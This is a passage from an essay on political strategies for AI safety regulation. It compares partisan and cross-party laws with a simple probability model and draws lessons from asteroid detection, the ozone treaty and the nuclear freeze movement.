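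Several readers thought the comparison too easy, because an attacker probably believes that fear will deter other executives. They also argued about Yudkowsky's claim that nonviolent movements succeed more often. One had reviewed the research on protests and was 90% confident that peaceful ones work and 80% confident that violent ones don't. Another suspected that violent movements rewrite the history when they win, and that few academics would publish a paper in favour of violence. A third pointed out that Yudkowsky had made the claim especially about states with functioning police, which excludes most of the famous revolutions. Even if some violent movements have taken power, the goal here is a rule that rival governments all enforce, and attacking a house in San Francisco can't bring that about.

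### The reply that law needs elections

Yudkowsky's essay says much more about what the law should contain than about how to get it passed. In *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Kuperman asks his admirers how they expect a strict treaty without a political movement. Many seem to hope that politicians will see the danger for themselves after a shocking incident or a wave of job losses. Kuperman thinks popular measures usually stall unless politicians fear losing their seats, and gives three examples:

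- Most Americans have supported legal marijuana since 2013, but it remains illegal under federal law.
- More Americans have favoured than opposed ending the embargo on Cuba since 1999, but the embargo, which began in 1960, continues.
- Asbestos kills thousands of Americans a year, but Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency full authority over it only in 2016, and the agency banned the main remaining type in 2024.

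The examples show that public support isn't enough, but they differ in what was missing. Supporters of legal marijuana got their way in about half the states, often through ballot measures. On Cuba, electoral pressure worked in favor of the embargo's supporters, though most people disagreed with them. Cuban Americans who cared intensely about the embargo lived mostly in Florida, which for decades was one of the closest states in presidential elections, while the majority cared about other things. The asbestos reform of 2016 passed with overwhelming support from both parties, which fits Curry and Lee's account of how laws pass. But it came 25 years after a court had struck down most of an earlier ban, which shows how long people may wait for reform.

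Kuperman ends by asking readers to support a presidential campaign by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a major donor to AI safety. A commenter compared a plan with a 10% chance that whichever ordinary candidate wins will accept a treaty with a plan that has a 1% chance of electing a committed outsider. The first plan is clearly better if the two are mutually exclusive. Kuperman answered that they aren't, because politicians will ignore the issue until a campaign shows them that voters care.

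On the commenter's figures, if the outsider's publicity raised the ordinary candidates' 10% above 11%, it would matter more than his chance of winning. But a campaign can also lower that figure. If the outsider runs for one party's nomination, voters in the other party may come to see the treaty as their opponents' cause.

Pressure on politicians doesn't have to come from a party or a candidate. *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which it credits to a movement and a conservative president. Lyndon Johnson was not a conservative, but the example still supports the point. The civil rights movement made the issue impossible to ignore, and the Act then passed the Senate with the votes of most members of both parties.

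### Comparing a partisan law with a shared one

A simple model helps show what each side of this argument has to assume. Suppose two parties alternate in office, one term each, and a coin toss decides which goes first. One party supports a strict safety law and has a 60% chance of passing it when in power. The other party always repeals the law when it takes over. In any given term, the probability that the law is in force is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%.

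Suppose advocates instead seek a law that both parties support and neither ever repeals. If it has a chance q of passing in each term until it succeeds, the probability that it is in force in the nth term is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 17%, that probability is 17% in the first term, 31% in the second and 43% in the third. The average over three terms is 30%, the same as for the partisan law. So a cross-party law can be less than a third as likely as a partisan one to pass in a given term and still provide as much protection over three terms.

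The chance it needs depends on how far ahead we look:

| Period that matters | Chance per term at which a cross-party law matches the partisan one |
|---|---|
| 1 term | 30% |
| 2 terms | 22% |
| 3 terms | 17% |
| 10 terms | 7% |

Someone who worries about engineered pandemics over the next 40 years should therefore be patient and seek cross-party agreement, but someone who expects superintelligence within four years will not have time to benefit from a law's durability. If the danger arrives in the first term, the partisan law gives a 30% chance of protection and the cross-party law, with q at 17%, gives 17%. If it arrives in the third term, the partisan law still gives 30%, but the cross-party law gives 43%.

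The model assumes that opponents always repeal a partisan law, but the record of repeals suggests that many such laws survive. If the partisan law were as permanent as the cross-party one, it would be in force 54% of the time over three terms, and the cross-party law would need a 34% chance of passing each term to match that.

This comparison also assumes that the two laws would reduce the risk equally. Parties may agree on a safety law because it requires very little. If the shared law reduced the risk by half as much as the partisan one, and opponents still repealed the partisan law every time, the shared law would need a 39% chance of passing per term instead of 17%.

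Interruptions matter more for some measures than for others. Asteroid discoveries and vaccines remain useful even if a later government repeals the laws or ends the funding that supported them. But a halt to AI development that lasts one term may achieve much less than half of what a two-term halt would, because companies can keep buying chips during it and resume work the day it ends.

Finally, the two routes affect each other. A party that campaigns on a strict law may make the other party refuse any law at all. It may also lead companies to support a milder shared law for fear of a stricter one. We can't tell from the model which is more likely, and this may matter more than all the other numbers.

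On this account, Yudkowsky's belief that the danger is close favours the partisan route, but he wants a treaty, and no single party has the votes to ratify one in the Senate. A president can join some agreements without the Senate, but the next president can leave them just as easily. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement under Obama, left under Trump, rejoined under Biden and left again when Trump returned.

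### Asteroids

Asteroids have caused less party conflict than almost any other danger. In July 1994 astronomers watched pieces of a comet hit Jupiter and leave dark marks, some as wide as the Earth. Congress had already asked NASA to study the danger, and in 1998 the agency committed to finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across within ten years. It reached that goal around 2010, and for most of that period it spent only a few million dollars a year. None of the asteroids it found is on course to hit Earth in the next century.

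In 2005 Congress set a harder target: finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres across by 2020. A Republican, Dana Rohrabacher, introduced the bill and named it after a Democrat, George Brown. Nobody campaigned against it, but NASA had found fewer than half of these asteroids by the deadline. A faster search required a space telescope costing more than $1 billion, which NASA doesn't plan to launch until 2027. The delay may have been a reasonable choice, since an asteroid of that size could destroy a city or a region but wouldn't threaten humanity. Still, no politician lost votes over the missed deadline. Support from both parties was enough to fund a cheap survey, but it didn't make an expensive one a priority.

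### The ozone layer

Protecting the ozone layer cost more and had opponents. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in aerosol cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Chemical companies disputed this. Many American consumers gave up aerosols anyway, and in 1978 the government banned CFCs in most of them. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third.

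Two years later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Some members of the Reagan administration resisted, but its economists calculated that preventing skin cancer deaths would be worth far more than the treaty would cost, and the president supported it. The Senate approved the treaty by 83 votes to 0. Governments later strengthened the treaty into an almost complete ban, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040.

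The industry's behaviour was crucial. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, endorsed international limits in 1986. It expected to sell substitutes and preferred one worldwide rule to an American rule that its foreign competitors could ignore. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it, which gave those countries a reason to join. After the Republicans took control of Congress in 1995, Tom DeLay, one of their leaders in the House, tried and failed to stop the phase-out. By then manufacturers had paid for the change and had little reason to want the old chemicals back.

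Both the public and experts working quietly contributed to the ozone treaty. Ozone became a public issue as newspapers covered the danger, shoppers changed what they bought, and environmental groups went to court, but it didn't become a contest between political parties.

### The nuclear freeze

The nuclear freeze became an election issue in the United States. In 1980 the arms researcher Randall Forsberg called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982 as many as a million people marched in New York. That November, eight of the nine states that voted on a freeze approved it, and about 70% of Americans supported it in polls.

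The movement then tried to turn this support into policy. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983, but amendments had weakened it so much that some members could vote for it and, within weeks, for a new nuclear missile. The Senate rejected the resolution. Walter Mondale, the Democratic candidate for president in 1984, supported a freeze and lost 49 states to Reagan, mostly for other reasons. The United States and the Soviet Union never adopted a freeze.

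Reagan became more conciliatory in public early in 1984 and began negotiating with Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985. In 1987 they agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles, which went further than a freeze. The world's stockpile has since fallen from more than 60,000 warheads to about 12,000. Historians disagree about how much credit the freeze movement deserves. The movement made arms control popular and gave Reagan an electoral reason to negotiate. But he already hated nuclear weapons privately, and little would have been possible without Gorbachev. Public interest faded along with the fear. Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, writes in the *Australian Book Review* that since the end of the Cold War it has been hard to get policymakers or the public to act on such dangers.

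### The danger or the strategy

The nature of the danger seems to explain most of the difference in party conflict between these cases, and a good part of the difference in results. Nobody makes money from asteroids, and no rival country gains if NASA finds one. CFCs had a few large producers, affordable substitutes and a measurable effect that scientists could photograph from space. Nuclear weapons were central to the defence of both superpowers, and the parties had been arguing about them for decades. An equally quiet campaign for a nuclear freeze would probably have achieved nothing, because the Pentagon and the missile makers would still have opposed it. Advocates didn't choose their strategies at random, so these histories alone don't show that quiet strategies work and partisan ones fail.

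Strategy mattered more within each case. Trade restrictions and a market for substitutes turned DuPont from an opponent into a supporter. Asteroid researchers got their first survey by asking for little money. The freeze campaign's proposal was simple enough for millions of people to vote for, but politicians could support it without giving up any particular weapon.

By these standards, protection against pandemics resembles the asteroid and ozone cases. Better ventilation and faster vaccines have few natural opponents, although COVID-19 showed that even vaccines can become a partisan issue. A strict limit on AI is closer to the nuclear case, because rich companies and a rival power oppose it and the industry has no safe substitute that would be equally profitable. Advocates of such a limit can avoid needless quarrels, but probably not conflict with these opponents.

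The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 shows that a political fight over nuclear weapons can still end in agreement. The Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5, only a few years after the fight over the nuclear freeze. Many conservatives disliked the treaty, but they found it hard to call Reagan naive because he had spent his career warning about the Soviet Union. A Democratic president who negotiated the same treaty would have found it much harder to win their votes.
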